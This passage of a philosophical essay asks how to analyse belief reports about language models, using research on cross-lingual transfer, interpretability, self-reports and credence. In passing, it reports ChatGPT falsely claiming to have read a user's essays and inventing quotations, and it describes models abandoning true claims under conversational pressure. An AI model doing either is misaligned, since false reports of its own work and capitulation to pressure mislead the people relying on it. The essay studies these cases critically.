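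Training can improve accuracy and agreement across languages separately. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared training methods in *PolyFact*, using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers produced the highest accuracy on questions like those in training, but not the most agreement. The method that increased agreement most didn't carry over to answers the model wrote freely. So even high agreement may reflect a habit the model learned for one kind of question.

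### Facts learned in one language

To find out whether a model can use a fact in a language it didn't learn the fact in, researchers have to control what it reads. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on two languages and added 2,048 invented facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions in both languages and fitted this equation:

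> accuracy in language A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

The ratio β_B/β_A gives the value of an exposure in language B relative to one in language A. A model that learns everything faster has a larger β_A and a larger β_B, so the ratio measures transfer separately from general ability. The researchers average the ratios for the two directions.

For a model with 360 million parameters, the average was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. At 0.9%, a model would need roughly 110 exposures in the other language to gain as much as it would from one in the language of the test. Larger models transferred more, but still very little. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9%, at which about 17 exposures in the other language would match one in the language of the test.

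Arabic and English differ in script, grammar and much else. To remove these differences, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English with the same words and grammar. Each token had a different number in the second copy, so nothing in the input identified "bicycle" in one copy as the same word in the other. Average transfer was −2.6%, which the researchers interpret as no transfer. It was −0.1% even when both copies contained the same text apart from the invented facts.

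When the two copies shared 20% of each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, the average rose only to 8.6%. Sharing 50% raised it to 82.7%. When matching tokens only started with identical embeddings, training moved them apart and the average was 78.6%. For real languages, the researchers used a dictionary to replace Arabic words with English ones before the model read them. This recovered up to 12.6% of the benefit of learning a fact in the language of the test.

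The two copies of English are a good test case for theories of content because their corresponding sentences are as close in meaning as sentences of two languages can be. If a model learns about Cultramive in the first copy and can answer only in that copy, sententialists and defenders of contents can still explain the failure the way they explain failures with paraphrases. But the experiment does rule out the idea that transfer fails only because real languages differ in meaning or culture.

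It doesn't quite create a Pierre, however. If the invented facts appear only in the first copy, the name "Cultramive" is new to the model in the second. The model is then like a person who has never heard of London, whereas Pierre has heard of it under two names. Guessing on a multiple-choice question also isn't denial. The researchers kept the models from reading the same document in both English and Arabic, whereas a commercial model may read many translations.

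*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested a model on facts about real things. The researchers continued the model's training in Persian after removing text about the things they planned to ask about, so any knowledge of those things had to come from English. The model's transfer score was 39.9%, which the researchers take to mean that some of its English knowledge was available in Persian but most was not. On the facts they class as non-transfer, accuracy was 24.4%, slightly below the 26.0% floor.

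### Facts edited in one language

Researchers can also change a fact in a trained model by altering some of its weights, as in the edit that made a model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. According to *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025), a model edited in one language should give the new answer, translated, when asked about the edited fact in another language. Its answers to unrelated questions in that language should stay the same.

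When current methods edit a fact in one language, the model's answers in other languages often don't change to match. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) found a gap between English and other languages after facts in Llama-3.1-8B were edited in English with three well-known methods. *CLM-Bench* (2026) also found that edits in one language often don't carry over to another.

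Both papers explain the failure geometrically. An edit adds a set of numbers to the weights, which we can picture as an arrow. The arrows that change the English answer and the answer in another language are nearly at right angles, so moving the weights along one barely moves them along the other. *CLM-Bench* takes this to challenge, at least for editing, the "interlingua" hypothesis that a model stores knowledge in a form all its languages share.

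But an edit is a crude way to give a model a belief. The Eiffel Tower edit had only a limited effect even in English. If an edit fails for both a French question and an English question with a different structure, we can't attribute the failure to translation. A fair test would compare translations with paraphrases in the original language. If the edit worked for the paraphrases but not the translations, that would be better evidence that the model stores the fact separately for each language.

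### Features that serve several languages

Interpretability researchers look for shared knowledge more directly, by examining a model's activations. Many of them use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a small number of parts. As *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) explains, it learns to approximate an activation h as a sum:

> h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + ...

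Each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, called a feature, and b is a constant. Each a is zero or positive and gives the strength of its feature in this activation. The autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, but only a few hundred are active at a time. Researchers guess what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it most. A feature that responded to both "London" and "Londres", and to little else, would be a good candidate for a shared representation of the city.

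Only some of a model's features depend on the language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found the language-specific ones mostly in the middle and late layers. They affect which language the model writes in and how well it performs in different languages. In *PolyFact*, the training method that carried over best to freely written answers was associated with less specialisation by language, which von Rad and colleagues consider consistent with more sharing between languages.

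But a feature that looks the same in two languages may not have the same effect in both. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this by intervening on individual features and finds that similar directions are not always interchangeable. It also cites earlier evidence that a model can answer consistently across languages without sharing representations between them. The study examined written reasoning, not factual recall, so it is only indirect evidence about what models believe about authors and cities.

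If researchers found a feature that responds to both "London" and "Londres", and altering it changed the model's answers about the city in both English and French, that would be strong evidence that the model is not in Pierre's position with respect to London. In Crimmins and Perry's terms, it would have one notion of the city, connected to two names. If its answers were still "jolie" in French and "not pretty" in English, something other than two separate notions of London would have to explain the difference.

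A feature for London should be active both when the model considers whether London is pretty and when it considers whether London is ugly, so the feature alone isn't a belief that London is pretty. Even a state for the whole belief, shared across languages, wouldn't settle what the report means. Carnap could say that we use an English sentence to classify this state, as we do with the reader in Lyon, while a propositionalist could say that the that-clause names its content. Separate states wouldn't settle it either, because Pierre's two states could still have contents that contradict each other.

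Lewis used Pierre to argue that what someone believes is a separate question from how a that-clause specifies it. He imagined a world in which the city Pierre heard about in France was really Bristol, which had become beautiful and been renamed "Londer", or "Londres" in French. London had decayed into slums, and Pierre ended up there. Everything would have seemed the same to him, and this world fits all his beliefs, even though London is not pretty there.

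Lewis concludes that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true even though the object of Pierre's belief is not the proposition expressed by "London is pretty". On his view, Pierre's belief is about whatever plays a certain role for him, such as being the city he heard about under the name "Londres". Lewis can therefore hold that beliefs have contents while denying that a that-clause always expresses the content of the belief it reports.

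He also points out that someone could be exactly like Pierre psychologically without believing that London is pretty, if a different city had played that role in his life. The same should be true of a model. Suppose "Mark Twain" had been the pen name of some other man, but people had written exactly the same texts about him. A model trained on those texts could have the same weights and features as ours and give the same answers in every language. But if we said "The model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*", we would be misreporting its belief, because we use the name for a man the model has no connection with.

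## Which analysis fits a model's statements about its own beliefs?

When observers report a model's belief, they choose the name in the that-clause and can choose the wrong one. In a self-report, such as "I believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*", the model supplies the name. The reporter is also the believer, so several of the mismatches that cause trouble in observers' reports can't arise.

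| Account | What the self-report relates the speaker to | What is easier in the first person |
|---|---|---|
| Russellian contents | the man, the book and the relation of writing | nothing: "Samuel Clemens" would report the same belief |
| Fregean contents | a structure of senses | the reporter's senses are the believer's own |
| Russellian contents plus notions | the Russellian content, believed through a particular notion | the report can be about the notion behind the speaker's own use of the name |
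| Metalinguistic | the sentence "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" | the speaker has just produced that sentence |
| ILF | the tree of that sentence, with its referents | the words in the tree are the speaker's own |
| Paratactic | the speaker's own utterance of the sentence | no second speaker's utterance has to match it |

The metalinguistic account benefits most from self-reports. Its hardest cases were believers who had never encountered the reporter's sentence, like the reader in Lyon, or who had no language at all, like the cat. In a self-report, the believer is also the reporter, so no synonym or translation is needed. The strict ILF theory, on which a report of Galileo's beliefs might have to use Galileo's words, benefits for the same reason.

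Self-reports don't help naive Russellians. If a model believes that Twain wrote the book but outputs "I don't believe that Samuel Clemens wrote it", they have to say that its self-report is false. Introspection wouldn't help the model correct the report, because the fact it has missed is about a nineteenth-century author.

However, a model can produce a sentence without believing it, since it may only be copying the words. The metalinguistic account requires the model to accept the sentence, but a model can accept a sentence without believing its content.

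### Opinions and beliefs

Daniel Dennett distinguished belief from opinion in "How to Change Your Mind", a 1978 essay that built on work by Ronald de Sousa. He reserved the word "belief" for states that guide behaviour. These come in degrees, and animals have them too. An opinion is a commitment to the truth of a sentence, so only a language user can have one, and the commitment does not come in degrees.

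A person's opinions and beliefs usually agree, but Zheng and colleagues discuss a case in which they don't. A visitor to a glass skywalk knows that it has passed its inspections and that people cross it safely all day. She sincerely says that it is safe, yet she steps back and expects the glass to give way. In Dennett's terms, she has the opinion that the skywalk is safe but not the belief.

An opinion is by definition a commitment to a sentence, so the metalinguistic account is right about reports of opinions. A model's self-report is also better evidence of an opinion than of a belief in Dennett's sense. If the model then defends the sentence, draws conclusions from it and withdraws it when someone points out a contradiction, it does much of what people do with their opinions. None of this shows how the model would act on the sentence outside the conversation.

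On the metalinguistic account, "I believe that S" means "I hold the sentence S true". This is much more attractive as a description of the evidence a self-report provides than as an account of its meaning. Suppose a model says that it believes Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, and an engineer who has tested it says, "It's right. It does believe that." If "believe" related the model to a sentence in the self-report but to a content in the engineer's reply, the engineer wouldn't be agreeing with the model. The verb therefore needs the same analysis in both places. Church's argument against the metalinguistic account also applies to "I believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" as much as to someone else's report of that belief.

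Some apparent self-reports aren't about the speaker. In "I believe it was Mark Twain", the first two words often just signal that the answer could be wrong. A model may include them when it gives an answer a probability of 0.7 and omit them at 0.99, even though the answer at 0.99 is the better candidate for something it believes.

### Do the words in a self-report mean anything?

Every account in the table assumes that the model has produced a meaningful sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. Their argument is short:

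1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have those attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window and mistakes it for a flying mammal. She says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, even though her listeners could easily interpret her words as true. Her intention seems to determine which of the two words spelled "bat" she used.

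They then extend the point to unambiguous words. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, so a speaker has to use one set of conventions rather than another. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. The attitudes they require can be unconscious, as long as Sita has a concept for each word she understands and these concepts explain what she says.

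Hattiangadi and Schoubye base the second premise on how models process text. Tokens often don't match words or other units of meaning. The same kind of network can be trained on brain scans or protein structures, and nothing in its numbers shows that they represent language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that if a model has any implicit beliefs, those beliefs are about which tokens tend to go together. They add that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever meaning is intended.

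The claim about "bat" is the weakest part of their case. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain that current models compute a different set of numbers for each occurrence of a word, depending on the surrounding text. Nearby words such as "tennis" and "serve" shift the numbers for "racket" in one direction, and words such as "din" and "banging" shift them in another. They cite strong evidence that models distinguish word senses in this way. This means that something inside the model can determine which "racket" it has produced, though it doesn't show that the model intends anything.

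Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute as a conflict between three claims: chatbots' outputs are meaningful, meaning requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that the outputs are meaningful. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that chatbots have intentions, along with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires communicative intentions, even when people speak or write.

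Their main evidence is slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant who says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" when she means to say "cats" loses the point. Her sentence is meaningful but false, although she never intended to use the word "rats". They hold that a word keeps its conventional meaning whenever a suitable process selects it, and that a causal chain back to the word's first use determines which word it is. They compare this to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though it doesn't intentionally follow the rules.

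Sita's case doesn't distinguish between the two views, because the word for the mammal is the one she intended and presumably also the one her mental vocabulary supplied. In the quiz, the intended word and the selected word differ, and the contestant's lost point favours Stone and Stojnić's view.

Other philosophers, including Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, have looked for a source of meaning outside the model, in the history of words. Someone who has read only one false claim about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because she got his name from people who used it for him. Models also get names from text with such a history, so they may also refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the reader has acquired a concept of Peano that explains her use of the name, and that models acquire no such concepts.

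*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to the programmers' intention to build something that outputs true and relevant sentences. But the programmers never decided what any particular name in an answer should refer to. Stone and Stojnić think this is why a chatbot's words can't simply get their meaning from its designers, as the words in a bank's form letter can.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to photocopiers, which produce meaningful pages without intending anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful, but they don't think the comparison works. Lederman and Mahowald require a model's outputs to be causally sensitive to whether people can understand them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the model is sensitive only to statistics, because training would have produced the same weights and outputs if English speakers had used exactly the same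 sentences with very different meanings.

That may refute the condition Lederman and Mahowald propose, but it doesn't show that outputs can't inherit meaning. A photocopier would also have worked exactly the same way if the words on the page had meant something else. The same goes for the imagined case in which "Mark Twain" was another man's pen name, which suggests that a name's reference depends on history as well as on the weights.

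### What follows for belief reports?

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model's statement "I believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" has only what they call ersatz meaning, which people give it by pretending that a competent speaker of English produced it. They think this pretence is often worthwhile, since people can learn a great deal from it. When an engineer says "The model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*", the sentence still has its ordinary meaning, because the words are the engineer's.

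But then nobody could use disquotation on the model's words, because the words would express nothing for the model to believe. An observer could still treat the words as behaviour, like a cat running towards the sound of a can, and look for the belief that best explains that behaviour.

If a model's outputs were meaningless, only some accounts of belief reports would apply to it. Carnap's original analysis would not, because it requires the believer to respond affirmatively to a sentence, and a meaningless output can't be an affirmative response. Quine's analysis would still apply, because even a mouse can stand in the relation he describes to an English sentence. Propositional accounts and accounts based on interpreted logical forms (ILFs) would also apply, since the reporter's clause supplies the content or the tree. On Davidson's account, "The model said that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry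 Finn*" would be false, because no output would say the same thing as the reporter's utterance. "The model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" could still be true if believing doesn't require an utterance.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would also reject the belief report, because they think models have no concepts from which to form such beliefs. The conclusion about models' words doesn't establish this further claim about their minds.

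If Stone and Stojnić are right instead, the self-report means what it appears to mean, but disquotation remains unreliable. They distinguish what a chatbot's sentence means from what the chatbot itself means or asserts, and they defend only the claim that the sentence has meaning. One of their examples is a false self-report. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word", but it hadn't retrieved the essays, and it quoted lines she had never written.

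Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call this reply false only if it has a meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the reply is false within the pretence. On either view, the reply does not show that ChatGPT believed it was reading the essays.

### "S, but I don't believe that S"

Chat models sometimes state a fact and add that, as language models, they have no beliefs. Taken literally, this closely resembles the kind of sentence in Moore's paradox, such as "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, but I don't believe that he did." Both halves could be true, since Twain could have written the book without the speaker believing it, but it sounds absurd for someone to assert both.

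If believing a sentence were the same as saying it, Moore's sentence would be false whenever anyone said it, even if they were reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. So a sententialist can't equate believing a sentence with saying it. The models' disclaimers sound less absurd than Moore's sentence, perhaps because many users read the factual part as they would a line in an encyclopedia.

Zheng and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families on such sentences. The researchers selected 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates that a language model had generated. They gave each statement three endings: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" and "but it isn't". In the first test, the prompt specified only that Robin had made the statement sincerely.

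Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them. Rewording the Moorean sentences or inserting other material in the middle didn't make any family of models accept them more often, so the judgement doesn't depend on one memorised string of words.

The models accepted Moorean sentences from Robin much more often when she was reading from her worksheet, but the worksheet didn't have this effect on every such sentence. When she had the same worksheet but said, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that," acceptance rose by only 10 percentage points on average with the models' reasoning mode off, and fell by 4 with it on.

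The researchers then asked whether these judgements came from reasoning about the speaker. They used a theory of communication in which a listener works out a speaker's situation from what she chose to say:

> P(situation given the words) is proportional to P(situation) × P(the speaker would say the words in that situation)

So if a speaker would never say something in a given situation, a listener who hears it should rule that situation out. Here are the four situations that the researchers used to explain the theory, applied to "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that it is":

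| Is it safe? | Robin's evidence | Robin's belief | What Robin does | Does the sentence make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | that it is safe | that it is safe | asserts | no |
| yes | none | none | asserts | no |
| yes | that it is safe | that it isn't | asserts | yes |
| no | that it isn't | that it isn't | reads "The skywalk is safe" aloud | yes |

A listener who went only by the literal meaning would get two of these cases wrong. In one, Robin has no evidence and no belief, so it makes no sense for her to assert the sentence, even though it is literally true. In the other, the skywalk is unsafe and the sentence is literally false, but she could still say it because she is reading aloud. The listener has to know what asserting requires and that reading aloud doesn't require it.

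The two candidate rules for assertion are to say only what your evidence justifies and to say only what you believe. They conflict when a speaker, Robin, has good evidence that a skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't, because only the evidence rule lets her call it safe. To find out which rule the models follow, the researchers described 12 situations and asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things in each. The answers from Qwen, Gemma and Haiku agreed more with the belief rule. With reasoning on, K2's answers agreed equally well with both.

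As listeners, the same models often contradicted their own predictions about speakers. They would predict that a frightened Robin would say the skywalk was not safe, then treat "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is" as something she might well have said. With reasoning off, the models in each family made this kind of mistake in 2% to 34% of the situations where they had ruled the sentence out as speakers, and with reasoning on, in 27% to 58%. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, which fits the researchers' view that the models were recalling a rule.

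The speakers' ratings do connect asserting with believing, but they concern a character called Robin and simple English sentences. A model that never outputs "S, but I don't believe that S" in its own voice may be following a well-known rule of usage without checking any belief of its own, so its avoiding such sentences is no reason to infer that it believes what it outputs.

### Does a self-report track anything inside the model?

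The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people usually answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world. For example, a woman who is asked whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about international relations rather than her own mind. A model could likewise answer "Do you believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*?" by answering "Did Mark Twain write *Huckleberry Finn*?" Its self-reports could then be accurate even if it had no access to its own internal states.

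A test of introspection therefore needs an internal state that researchers can identify without asking the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey added known concepts to models' activations and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best models sometimes named the concept, but usually didn't. Naming it shows some sensitivity to an internal state, but a concept such as bread isn't a belief, because there is no that-clause to report.

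The Eiffel Tower edit suggests a closer test. If an edited model directs tourists to Rome but outputs "I believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", its self-report does not track the state that guides its advice. In Dennett's terms, its opinion differs from its belief. If it outputs "I believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", the self-report tracks the edit, but possibly only because the model answered the question of where the tower is.

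Rewording a request for a self-report is also harder than rewording a factual question. "Do you believe that Twain wrote it?" and "Are you convinced that Twain wrote it?" have the same that-clause, but being convinced is a stronger state, so a model can answer yes to the first and no to the second without contradicting itself. The same difficulty arises in translation if the other language's verb is stronger or weaker than "believe". *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Jared Moore and colleagues, which found that models' answers were reasonably consistent across rewording and translation on simple topics and less so on controversial ones. A model could pass that test and still give unstable answers about what it believes.

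Sokol and colleagues studied conversational pressure. They chose five claims that a model should be very reluctant to give up, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4, and argued for the opposite without offering specific evidence. In some prompts they appealed to friendship and trust. In others they told the model that it was only repeating its training data, used its earlier concessions against it, or criticised its way of arguing. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgement, but not if it only admitted uncertainty.

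The researchers tested eight models in October 2025 and eight newer ones in February 2026, running five conversations for each model and claim. Every model gave way at least once. The October models typically gave way within three to eight turns. Some of the February models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship and gave way only after longer philosophical arguments.

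A single failure in five conversations meets the study's criterion, and Sokol and colleagues don't report how often models gave way. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether a conversation stopped when the model gave way, so the figures for turns are hard to compare. All the conversations were in English, and later models may hold out better.

How the newer models gave way matters more here than how long they took. They first conceded something about themselves, for example that their confidence was "merely distributional weight", then treated this as a reason to doubt the particular claim, and finally abandoned the claim. A person might admit that she has no answer to the sceptic and still believe that the Earth is round, though the researchers didn't test people. In these conversations, the models adjusted their claims about the world to fit what they had said about themselves,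 and their self-reports weren't tracking an earlier state.

We would expect opinions to behave this way, since someone can lose an opinion by losing an argument. But we can't tell whether any belief changed too. After a user asked DeepSeek's model to take a risk, the model said that the Earth is flat, but it may have been playing along. The researchers' prompts disallowed this, and the researchers excluded answers that models explicitly framed as hypothetical, but a model can pretend without saying so. Sokol and colleagues suggest checking whether the internal representation of the claim changes when a model gives way.

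### What does "I" refer to?

Self-reports from two conversations can contradict each other only if "I" refers to the same believer in both. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chalmers considers four candidates for that believer. He rejects the model, and also the hardware, because a service can move a conversation from one machine to another. The third candidate is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever the hardware. But some services switch models mid-conversation, for instance from a standard model to a reasoning model, and Chalmers wants the believer to survive the switch. He therefore chooses the thread, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

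*Where is the Mind?* argues that the virtual instance is the better choice of believer even when the model changes. Suppose a standard model outputs "I believe that Mark Twain wrote it", and a reasoning model then takes over and outputs "I no longer believe that." On Chalmers's view, one believer has changed its mind. If the believer is the virtual instance, the second believer never held the belief, and the words "no longer" are a mistake.

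"I" might also refer to a character. At the end of *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck complains about the trouble of making a book, so a model playing him could reasonably output "I believe that I wrote this book." That would accurately report Huck's belief, but not what the weights or the thread believe about the novel's author. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) adds the service and the conversational role to the candidates. It warns against "deictic laundering", which is inferring that a conscious self is present from the fact that "I" refers to something. The warning is fair, but a self-report of belief doesn't need that inference, because it is true as long as "I" refers to something that has the belief.

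The accounts of belief reports differ on how to treat "I" inside the that-clause. If models in two conversations output "I believe that I am helpful", the quoted sentence is the same, so a simple metalinguistic account assigns them the same object of belief. An ILF account separates them, because each tree contains whatever its "I" refers to. But an observer has to say "The model believes that it is helpful", and the tree for that clause contains the word "it", so on the strict ILF theory the observer's report relates the model to a different object than the model's own report does. On a Russellian account, the two reports agree as long as "I" and "it" refer to the same thing, because the words then contribute the same thing to the content. An observer who can't decide what "I" refers to can still quote the output and identify the conversation, but that only reports which words appeared and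 leaves open whether anything believes them.

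## Which analysis fits beliefs attributed from a model's behaviour?

Suppose a model sorts a library's books by author, outputting only shelf numbers, and puts *Huckleberry Finn* next to *Tom Sawyer*. A librarian checks the shelves and says, "The model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*." The model has not produced that sentence or either of Twain's names. On the same evidence, she could have said "Samuel Clemens" or "the author of *Tom Sawyer*" instead of "Mark Twain".

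The metalinguistic account did well with self-reports because the believer had just produced the sentence. It loses that advantage when the belief is attributed from behaviour. A sententialist has to relate the model to a sentence that the librarian picked, and a defender of interpreted logical forms (ILFs) has to relate it to a tree built from her words. A propositionalist needs only a content that fits what the model did, but many contents may fit.

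### Radical interpretation

In a 1973 article, Donald Davidson called working out what someone believes and means from scratch "radical interpretation". David Lewis replied in 1974 with his own version, about a man called Karl. At the start we know nothing of Karl's beliefs, desires or language. We have to work them out together, because whether Karl says a sentence depends both on what he means by it and on what he believes. Lewis wanted each of Karl's beliefs expressed both in Karl's language and in ours.

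As Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter can use only Karl's behaviour, but Lewis's can use every physical fact about him, including what happens in his brain. Chalmers adds a version for AI systems, in which the evidence is the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. Nobody could collect all the facts about Karl's brain, but researchers can collect nearly all the computational facts about a network.

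The extra evidence could matter to the librarian. One model might assign shelf numbers using information about who wrote each book, while another might have learned only which titles libraries keep together. If the two would behave identically in every possible test, Davidson's interpreter has no grounds for attributing different beliefs to them, but Lewis's interpreter might.

But the librarian can't work out which name to use from facts about the network. Those facts don't even determine which man the belief is about, since that depends partly on whom the training texts were about. Chalmers suggests that an interpreter who lacks facts about the environment can often use a description instead, such as "the clear liquid around here" for water. The librarian could say "the man these texts credit with the novel". This would change the sentence and the tree, and on a Russellian account the content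 of the report too, but it would hardly affect her predictions.

A sententialist can reply, following Quine, that the model needn't have any contact with the librarian's sentence, because the librarian is choosing the English sentences that best organise the model's behaviour. This reply works only if the sentences are taken together with their meanings. The word "wrote" in an ILF theorist's tree must also be taken with its meaning.

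### Thought logs and maps

Chalmers's programme of *propositional interpretability* aims to explain an AI system's behaviour and mechanisms through its attitudes to propositions. Its long-term goal is a "thought log" that lists these attitudes as they change. For a chess program, a log might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. The log may have to leave out most of what the system believes, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q.

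Chalmers draws on two principles from the philosophy of mind to decide what an internal state represents. One concerns information, or what the state correlates with, and the other concerns use, or what the state leads the system to do. Kenneth Li and colleagues obtained evidence of both kinds in 2023 with a network trained to play Othello. They used probes to read the positions of black and white tiles from the network's activations. When they changed the activations for a square from the black pattern to the white one, the network produced moves that suited a white tile there. Neither result requires the network to have a sentence about the board.

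The network's representation of the board could be more like a map than a list of sentences. A map can be accurate or inaccurate, and we can specify its content as a set of possible worlds or as a spatial structure. Chalmers calls attitudes to contents like these *generalised propositional attitudes*, and he wants to include such cases, along with a mouse's map of its surroundings. If the network's representation is like a map, "The network believes that there is a black tile on e4" describes one of the map's 64 squares.

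It is easy to assign a content to a map on the possible-worlds account, because a map divides the worlds that match it from those that don't. It is harder on accounts that treat a content as built like a sentence. A sententialist can answer that sentences often describe parts of maps, as "Lyon is south of Paris" describes part of a map of France. An ILF theorist can say the same about trees. However, the tree for the Othello report would contain little besides words. "E4" names a square, but we can't prove which tile is on e4 just by assuming that a black one is there, so "tile" has no referent in the tree.

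Chalmers also allows for propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express, which might require new notation. If a system believed such propositions, English couldn't report everything it believes, whichever analysis of English reports is right.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested what an observer gains by attributing a belief to a model. They used 500 cases from each of three domains: patients in a US health survey who might have chronic kidney disease, players in the game Werewolf who might secretly be werewolves, and social science experiments in which one condition might produce a higher average than the other. They asked each of nine models for 16 outputs per case.

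| What the prompt asked for | Prompts | Example for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| A probability | 1 | a number between 0 and 1 |
| A choice from five options | 2 | "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| A plain decision | 1 | whether to screen the patient |
| A decision with a threshold | 4 | screen if the probability of disease is at least 10% |
| A decision with costs | 4 | missing the disease costs nine times as much as an unnecessary screening |
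| A bet | 4 | win nine points if the patient has the disease, lose one if not |

The examples in the last three rows should all lead to the same choice. Someone who wants the best expected result should act whenever the probability is above 1/(9 + 1), or 10%.

Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number z, the model's degree of belief in a given case, could account for all 16 outputs. For yes-or-no decisions they used this equation:

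> log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of z)

They fitted a and b separately for each decision and required b to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes action more likely. Suppose a model is equally likely to accept or decline a bet when z is 10%. If b is 1, it accepts about 79% of the time when z is 30%. If b is 4, it accepts over 99% of the time, so its choices nearly follow a strict threshold.

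To test the idea, they estimated z for new cases from the three probability judgements alone and used it to predict all 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the judgements from the decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much worse for less capable models, whose choices still tended to follow z, but weakly and with a lot of noise.

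The most capable models also remained predictable when the researchers fitted the equation to two domains and tested it on the third, or fitted it to two ways of framing a decision and tested it on another. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, asking for a probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive power of the other outputs combined. Weaker models often behaved differently when the researchers presented an equivalent choice as a bet, usually acting only at a higher probability.

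Carnap's original analysis, on which believing is being disposed to say yes to a suitable sentence, fits these results poorly. A model may accept a bet at nine to one that a patient has a disease while thinking the disease unlikely, so it would say no if asked whether the patient has it. Yet accepting the bet and saying no are evidence of the same degree of belief. The observer needs to attribute a state that underlies differently worded requests and answers and is not identical with any of them.

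But the study varied the decisions the models had to make using the claim much more than it varied the claim. The prompts always called the disease "chronic kidney disease (CKD)" and always used the same name for the suspected player. A sententialist can therefore say that z measures how strongly the model believes the sentence "This patient has chronic kidney disease", and an ILF theorist can say the same of the sentence's tree. To test these replies, researchers would have to keep the decisions the same and change the names.

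The results also don't settle which theory of content is right. The patients were real people, but a model received only a profile giving facts such as age, sex and body mass index. The model's belief could be about the actual patient, as on a Russellian account, or its content could present the patient as someone who fits the profile, as on a Fregean account. If two patients had identical profiles, the model would receive identical prompts, and its answers couldn't show which kind of content it believed. The possible-worlds account also fits the results, because none of the decisions depended on distinguishing necessarily equivalent claims.

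The number z also describes a model in a particular situation. In a further experiment with two models, Smolin and Wilder generated five pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases in each domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation within a case was due to differences in the reasoning that preceded the question. A report about "the model" can therefore leave out a difference between situations that the observer needs to know, whether the report names a content or a sentence.

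### Do reports of credence mean what they say?

When researchers say that a model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, they may literally be attributing a degree of belief to it, or they may be using a convenient shorthand. Keeling and Street defend the literal reading in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024). Such reports look like descriptions of the model, and researchers support them with experiments, as they would any factual claim.

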